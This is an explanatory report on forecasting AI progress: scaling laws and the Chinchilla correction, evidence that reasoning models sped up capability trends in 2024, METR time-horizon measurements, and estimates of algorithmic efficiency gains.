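Pretraining also gave forecasters a formula for predicting the loss a model would reach with a given amount of compute. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or fragment of a word), take the natural logarithm, average over a large text and reverse the sign. A loss of 1.94, for example, means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%.

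In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with as few as 768 parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two did not limit performance. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference to the loss.

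The training cost of a model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore have a larger model or more data, and has to choose. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text.

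This may seem odd, since the loss in their fits fell slightly faster with data than with model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models learn more from each token, so they need less text to reach the same loss. Developers followed the advice, enlarging their models while still training each on roughly 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had 530 billion.

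### How Chinchilla changed the recipe

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with over 400 models, most of them larger than Kaplan's. They summarised the results in the formula that people now usually mean by "the scaling law":

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

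To find the best use of a fixed budget, one replaces D with C/6N and looks for the N that gives the lowest loss. This N grows as C raised to the power β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that α and β are nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio almost constant at about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of 0.46 from the formula, and 0.49 and 0.50 from two other analyses of their runs.

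The gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.5 is easy to overlook at small scale. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the recommended model size is 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's approach and 2.9 billion under Hoffmann's. Gopher's budget was 576 times larger. Extrapolating to that budget gives about 480 billion parameters with Kaplan's exponent and 69 billion with Hoffmann's.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher. Their formula allows a comparison of the two:

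| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was so large that making it larger would have helped very little, but it had far too little training data. Chinchilla was smaller, which hurt its performance slightly, but it trained on more text, which helped more. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of them. Gains on some other tests may be partly due to leakage, since a model that trains on more text is more likely to have seen the answers.

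The two models would look the same on a graph of training compute, although the improvement was an efficiency gain of the kind that analysts now try to measure. The trend in model size did not continue. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier found that the parameter counts of language models were doubling every four to eight months after a break between 2016 and 2018. Even at the slower rate, growth from Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021 would have led to a model with about 9 trillion parameters by July 2024. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released that month, had only 405 billion parameters, although Epoch AI estimates that it used 44 times as much compute as Megatron-Turing NLG.

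### Why the first exponent was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the cause was the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, so the rate was still high when a short run would have ended.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) checked this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting possible errors one at a time, using over 900 training runs. The reproduction gave exponents of 0.84 and 0.86 on two datasets. Kaplan's raw figure was 0.88, before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

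The first error was that Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the network's last layer, which converts its internal numbers into probabilities for each token. This understated the compute used by the larger models by about 10% and by the smallest by about 90%. Counting the last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70.

The next factor was the warm-up, an initial phase in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient just to complete it. Shortening the warm-up for smaller models reduced the exponent to 0.60. Hoffmann and colleagues had favoured a different explanation, the schedule for lowering the learning rate, but matching that schedule to each run reduced the exponent only slightly further, to 0.57.

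The last correction was to the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. When every model used the same large batch, the small ones were adjusted only a few hundred times. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and related settings for each model size, they obtained 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other, even with a constant learning rate after the warm-up.

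All three errors mainly affected small models, but they skewed the slope of the fitted line and so distorted predictions for larger models. The errors could not be detected from the quality of the fit. In the reproduction of Kaplan's result, the uncorrected line explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size, about as much as the corrected line did.

### What kind of law is this?

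Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which describes the behavior of a gas as a whole without most details of its molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of those molecules, but Kaplan and colleagues could only hope that someone would find an equivalent theory for language models. Without one, the exponents come entirely from fitting curves to experimental results, and they are specific to a type of network, a collection of text, a training procedure and a way of counting compute.

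Both teams found smooth power laws with diminishing returns, and that general shape has held up better than the numbers. After all of Porian and colleagues' corrections, the best achievable loss still followed a power law that levels off. The advice on how to divide a budget between parameters and data is less reliable. Other researchers have confirmed that the two should grow at about the same rate, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), but the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the text is of higher quality.

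The three analyses by Hoffmann and colleagues diverge when extrapolated to very large models. For a model with a trillion parameters, their estimates of the optimal amount of training data are 21, 27 and 94 trillion tokens. The data also curved slightly where the formula assumes a straight line, which suggests that the best models at large compute budgets may be smaller than the formula predicts.

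Developers may also want something other than the lowest loss for a given training budget. A small model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects many users has a reason to train one on more tokens than the formula gives. Epoch AI's compute estimate for the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, implies about 2 trillion training tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter. A forecaster who expected all developers to use 20 tokens per parameter would have been wrong about this model even if the scaling law were exact.

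A scaling law is a good guide to the loss of the next, larger run that uses the same training method. Over longer periods the method may change, and the limits that the law seems to imply may change with it. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own formulas would contradict each other at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the predicted loss would be lower than the slowly growing supply of training text allowed. They expected the laws to break down there or earlier. Less than two years later, Megatron-Turing NLG was trained with close to that much computation, and GPT-4 later used more than 20 times as much.

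The contradiction came from letting training data grow only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In Kaplan's formulas, the lowest loss that the data allows would then fall as C^−0.026, more slowly than the overall trend in loss, which fell as C^−0.050. If data grows as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the first exponent becomes −0.048 and the two fall at almost the same rate.

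## Did reasoning models break the capability trend in 2024?

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. If reinforcement learning for reasoning sped up progress, capability scores should rise faster from about that date.

By most measures, reasoning models did break the capability trend in 2024. However, the best-fitting date for the change is five months before the release of o1-preview, and the evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming.

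### Testing for a break

An analyst can fit two curves to the same scores and compare them. One is a straight line. The other consists of two straight lines that join at a break date t₀:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

The last term is zero until t₀, so the score rises by b points a year before t₀ and by b + c points a year afterwards.

The joined lines always fit at least as well as the single line, because setting c to zero turns them into one. The comparison therefore needs a penalty for extra parameters. Two standard formulas provide it, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

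AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2 × k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the fitted line, and k is the number of parameters. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. The single line has two parameters and the joined lines have four. With 17 data points, the two extra parameters add 4 to the AIC and 5.7 to the BIC, so the joined lines score better on each measure only if their closer fit lowers it by more than that.

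### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI ran this test on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but only the 17 that set a new record on release counted towards the trend. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one with the smallest squared error.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
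|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The joined lines lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. If a break and a single line are considered equally likely at the start, the difference in BIC makes a break nearly six times as likely. Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the joined lines had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

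These odds probably overstate the evidence for a break, because BIC counts the break date as one ordinary parameter. Unlike Triacca and Pasini's test for global warming, it does not correct for searching for the best date.

The break date is so uncertain because few record-setting models came out around that time. Only six of the 17 precede the break, and four of those came out within about the first three months. The only two in the next two years were GPT-4, in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, so the data fit any break date between those two releases almost equally well. The earliest scores are also imprecise. Gopher's, for example, is 104, with an interval from 82 to 110.

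A forecaster who extended the old trend line from April 2024 would have fallen another 7.1 points behind each year. By mid-December 2025 the forecast would have been 12 points too low, or nearly a year and a half of progress at the old pace. At roughly 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, that is more than two doublings.

### Eight curves and four measures

The test for a break compared the joined lines only with a single straight line, but progress could have sped up gradually, without a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed this by comparing eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code for machine-learning problems.

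Three of the curves consisted of straight lines: a single line, a line with an optional break, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five bent upwards smoothly. The gentlest accelerated only logarithmically, and the steepest, a hyperbola, reached infinity at a finite date.

The comparison used expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how well it predicted later scores. They then added one observation at a time, refitting and testing the curves at each step, until the data ran out. Their main criterion was the average error over the following six months. This is a more demanding test than a close fit to past data, because the curve has to predict scores that were not used to fit it.

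Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The broad conclusions held when the researchers counted only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also held when the data were converted to daily values, which keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

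On each measure, though, several of the smoothly accelerating curves also performed well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The choice of curve matters little over six months but a great deal over five years, because separate straight lines imply that the present pace will continue, while an exponential curve implies that the pace will keep rising.

The winning curve also depends on separating reasoning models from other models, which nobody could have done in early 2024 because there were no reasoning models before September of that year. Even a forecaster who knew this curve-fitting method would have had only the slower line.

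WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, which may explain the steady pace. But WeirdML scores cover only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test for a break could easily have missed one.

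### Why the estimated slopes differ

In a later analysis using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier had advanced by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. Both figures are lower than those in the first analysis, which divided the data differently.

| | First analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
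| Record-setting models | 17 | 10 non-reasoning, 13 reasoning |
| Division of the data | By date | By type of model |
| Slower slope (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster slope (points a year) | 15.5 | 14 |
| Jump between the lines | Not allowed | About 4.7 points |

The slower slope is mainly due to the later analysis starting with GPT-4. The first analysis started with Gopher, so it included the rise of about 22 points in the 15 months between Gopher and GPT-4.

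The faster slope is lower when the two lines are fitted separately, because they don't have to meet. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the line for other models. Joined lines can't include that jump, so the second line has to be steeper to make up the difference. The later analysis also used scores from 2026 and a newer version of the index, which will have changed both slopes somewhat.

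If capability had jumped once and then kept growing at its old rate, the old trend line would have stayed 4.7 points too low. By June 2026 it was about 18 points too low, so roughly three quarters of the error came from the steeper slope.

The later analysis suggests that the departure from the old trend was visible within a few months, whereas climate scientists may need decades to confirm a change of slope. It gives a 90% range for the next record on the non-reasoning line. When o1-mini came out, its score of 136.6 was just below the top of that range, 137.7. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, above the top of the range, which was then 139.2. The range benefits from hindsight because it uses data up to February 2025. Two models were also too few to show whether progress had jumped once or would stay faster.

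### Did the speed-up start before o1?

The fitted break in April 2024 precedes the first reasoning models by five months. A data error may be one reason. The first analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a May 2024 release date and a score of 132.3. The later data from Epoch AI contain two versions, one from May that scores 127.2 and one from September that scores 132.7. The first analysis seems to have combined the September version's score with the May version's date. This would have put a gain of about 5 points four months too early, which could have made the fitted break earlier.

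The date of one model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because non-reasoning models also improved faster in 2024. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year, up to GPT-4.5, it rose by 11.1 points, close to the 14 points a year that reasoning models gained.

GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was at the bottom of that interval, progress in the year after GPT-4 was about 6 points instead of almost none. Even then, non-reasoning models improved nearly twice as fast the next year. Developers may have found better training data, or they may already have been applying reinforcement learning to models that answered without long chains of reasoning, but we can't determine which from the scores alone.

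Epoch AI acknowledges that the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not perfectly clean. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning after pretraining, their models began writing out reasoning, and inference-time compute grew. Because these changes arrived together, a line fitted to release dates cannot separate their effects. The trend seems to have broken in 2024, and reasoning models seem to account for much of the later gain, but the term "reasoning models" is partly a label for all of these changes.

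### Will the faster pace last?

The cause of the faster trend affects how long it is likely to last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from early 2026, predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. When reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute, developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. For example, a developer can increase reinforcement learning fiftyfold by raising its share of a fixed amount of compute from 1% to 50%. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute.

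By mid-2025, AI companies had used up some of the room to scale up reinforcement learning. In notes on training compute, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much compute as pretraining. A slide xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied that the model's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining, though Epoch AI's own estimate was lower.

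Progress on the ECI had not slowed by the middle of 2026. The record rose from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. This is close to the slope of 15.5 in the first analysis, which had no data from these months, so the agreement is a modest out-of-sample confirmation. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5, while the trend line had reached 165. Less than three months without a new record is too short to count as a slowdown.

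The pace could also hold for a new reason if AI begins to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this possibility at one company.

### New tasks, new doubling time

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, also began rising faster. Epoch AI found that the best-fitting break in METR's series was in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out, with a speed-up of 40%. That is about half the speed-up in the ECI.

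These figures come from METR's original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. As models improved, the best of them failed fewer and fewer of these tasks. In January 2026 METR therefore introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a response to the need for much longer tasks. METR also removed some flawed tasks.

The time horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 when measured on the old tasks, and every 131 days when measured on the new ones. Extended over two years, the first rate gives 21-fold growth and the second 48-fold, so changing the tasks alone more than doubled the forecast.

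Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, then the longest, rose only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-4's horizon, at the start of the period, fell from 5.4 minutes to about 4 minutes, and both changes make the trend line steeper.

Doubling times for shorter periods are even less certain, because each estimate uses few models. Using the old tasks, Kwa and colleagues concluded only that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, compared with 210 historically. These figures look more like a gradual acceleration than a sudden break. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR used only six data points when it first suggested a speed-up, to one doubling every three to five months. On the new tasks, it puts the recent doubling time at about three and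 a half months, or tenfold growth a year.

Two reanalyses suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it sometimes comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time might also change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possibility the check could not cover.

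Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

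This could have undermined the trend, since the best models of 2023 and early 2024 were in that range. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. On a common scale, these ability scores followed METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The flat stretch is a good reason to distrust the conversion into minutes, but it does not account for the speed-up.

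### The limits of the newest measurements

The time horizon is much less useful for judging whether the pace changed again in 2026. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval spans about 16 months of progress. The estimate is imprecise because METR has few very long tasks, and the times people take on them are more often guessed than measured.

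In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page for its current estimates, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also cautions that the page is not a complete record of the most capable models. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published horizon when METR listed the missing models.

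*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a newer update from METR, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work.

### Gains where a program can check the answer

The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, and both suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to verify.

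METR's original tasks have the same bias, since all of them involved software engineering or research, as *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) acknowledges. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons were very different. This is evidence of steady growth outside software, but it does not show that this growth accelerated in 2024.

Automatic scores may also overstate how useful an AI agent's work is. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored by an algorithm. Most jobs involve goals that no program can score and work with other people, so a time horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do a typical day's work.

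METR's update of November 2026 included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show that judgement lags behind coding, but there are no comparable scores from 2023 and 2024 to establish whether judgement also began to improve faster when reasoning models arrived.

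## How large are the algorithmic gains that trend lines miss?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that yields the same capability from less compute. Developers can count the chips and days a training run took, but they cannot measure the quality of their methods and data as directly. Analysts therefore infer algorithmic progress by estimating how much of a rise in capability the additional compute should have produced and attributing the rest to better methods and data.

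Most estimates put the gain from better algorithms at between twofold and tenfold a year, which would make it about as important as the growth in compute. But these estimates are very uncertain, and part of what analysts record as better algorithms may be a side effect of using more compute.

### From a capability gain to an efficiency gain

Analysts combine the two sources of progress in a quantity called effective compute:

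effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If methods and data become three times as efficient, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations should perform as well as an older type of model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency twofold to sixfold. Multiplied together, these rates increase effective compute 10-fold to 30-fold a year, or 1,000-fold to 27,000-fold over three years.

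The multiplication is valid only if no gain is counted twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic improvements were worth about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this figure may double-count some gains. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and utilization drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers raise utilization back to 60%, the cluster becomes 1.5 times as productive. But an analyst who already counts all the new chips at 60% should not also count that gain as algorithmic progress.

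The formula from Ho and colleagues, capability = k × log(training compute) + b, can turn test scores into an efficiency gain. Suppose better methods and data raise b by Δb over a year. A developer who only wants to match last year's model can now cut compute until the loss in the first term cancels the gain in b:

k × log(old compute ÷ new compute) = Δb

The logarithm is the natural one, so

efficiency gain = old compute ÷ new compute = exp(Δb ÷ k)

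Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, since these share methods and data and so have the same b. They had enough data for only three families, each with four models. They then subtracted k × log(compute) from each model's capability score to get its b, and measured how fast b rose among frontier models.

The first LLaMA family gave k = 0.18 and Δb = 0.30 a year, which implies a yearly efficiency gain of exp(0.30 ÷ 0.18), or about fivefold. Keeping Δb at 0.30 but using LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 would give about 12-fold. The actual gap between the two families' estimates is wider because Δb also depends on k. If compute contributes less to capability, more of the observed rise is attributed to methods and data. With k = 0.12, Ho and colleagues found Δb = 0.40 and an efficiency gain that they round to 20-fold. Their central estimate, which uses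 the average k of 0.168, is about sixfold a year. With each family's margin of error included, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold.

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see why k matters so much:

efficiency gain = exp(capability gain ÷ k) ÷ growth in compute

Each year, capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 points and compute grew about fivefold. If k = 0.168, compute alone would have had to grow 26-fold to produce that rise, so methods and data account for the remaining factor of about 5. If k = 0.12, compute would have had to grow 98-fold, and the remaining factor is about 20.

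Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and other analyses of the same data did not resolve the question. Estimating k from all models with known compute gave a gain of only 2.7-fold a year at the frontier. That method probably overestimates the effect of compute, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Direct comparisons of models with similar capability gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold. A single pair can give an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, that pace would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

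### Why the estimates disagree

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

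Later researchers have taken different approaches. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods and extrapolated the differences to larger scales (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared 809 released models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions (*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, 2026). In the experiment behind Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), researchers trained small models using the published recipe and the public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025.

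| Study | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores and training compute | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2022–2025 | About 3.5× | No range for the shared gain |
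| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models retrained with old recipes and data | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

The narrow ranges are misleading. The range for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only making the difference between two fitted exponents 25% smaller or larger. The range for the retraining experiment covers noise in the test scores but not the choice of recipes and text collections. Mertens and colleagues found a shared gain of 7.5-fold between their first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

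The estimates also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues compared how well models predict the same text, so their experiments could not measure gains from better training data. The retraining experiment included better data, but used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, about a millionth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Anson Ho, who led two of the studies in the table, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress is about tenfold a year, including improvements after pretraining, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, but for how quickly later models reach a level that others have already reached. Such figures can be high because of distillation, in which developers train a small model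 on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Whoever trains the small model does save compute, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

Individual cases also suggest a gain of several-fold a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, which according to Epoch AI implies twofold to fivefold progress a year. But a tenfold gain a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. That is difficult to explain by inventions alone, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

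### Two changes account for most of the reconstructed gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. The most important was the Transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments in which they replaced one component of a small, modern Transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function, which shapes the signals inside the network, made it 1.17 times as efficient. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5%. The two largest gains came from a better way of adjusting the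 network's parameters and from moving a step that keeps its internal numbers in range, and each was less than twofold.

These gains did not multiply. Four of the changes should have produced a 3.55-fold gain together but produced 1.33-fold. With the switch from LSTMs included, the separate gains would have multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would probably run worse than the original Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much of the progress was due to the engine. In the retraining experiment, better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and better data a 12-fold gain, which would multiply to 44-fold, but the overall gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to 15-fold over six years.

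Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 20 or 29 million. After they subtracted the loss that no model can avoid, the remaining loss fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers, where C is training compute. The Transformers' advantage therefore grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A Transformer without four of the later improvements had an exponent of −0.089, so those improvements barely changed the slope.

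Extending the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe together make up 88% of the total gain, measured on a log scale because the gains multiply. The Chinchilla figure comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data.

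The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers extrapolated their trend line by a factor of more than 100,000. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, making the gap between the exponents 25% smaller reduces the total gain from 3,360-fold to 485-fold, and making it 25% larger raises the total to 35,860-fold. The LSTM's slope may also understate how well LSTMs can scale, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. The central estimate of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain, and better data may account for some of the difference.

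The finding that large gains depend on scale is more secure than the estimated total, because the two lines already separate in the experiments, before any extrapolation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the true share may be higher than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

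### How one change can be worth 4 times or 16 times

A single invention can look like years of progress if it changes the exponent that relates error to compute. For example, suppose a model's error falls as C^−0.2 under an old method and C^−0.3 under a new one, where C is compute, measured in units that make the two methods equally good at C = 1.

| Compute with the new method | Error | Compute the old method needs | Efficiency gain |
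|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1× |
| 16 | 0.44 | 64 | 4× |
| 256 | 0.19 | 4,096 | 16× |

At 16 units, switching to the new method saves three quarters of the compute, a fourfold gain. At 256 units, the same method saves fifteen sixteenths, a sixteenfold gain. The gain in this example grows as the square root of compute. If developers quadruple compute every year, they go from 16 to 256 units in two years, and the measured gain doubles each year. An analyst who compares each new model with the old method would report twofold algorithmic progress a year, even though the new method had not changed.

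A rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the analyst specifies the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers if the mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain. An analyst who compared the models with last year's would also find no algorithmic progress.

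The example also suggests why important inventions can be hard to recognise. A researcher who tested the new method with one unit of compute would see no benefit, and with less than one unit the new method would do worse than the old one. This may be partly why nobody corrected Kaplan's recipe until 2022.

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. They suggest that the smooth rise in algorithmic efficiency may partly reflect this steady growth in compute rather than a steady supply of new ideas.

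### How much developers differ

The studies that fit one curve to the whole industry average over large differences between companies. Mertens and colleagues separated these differences with a regression:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

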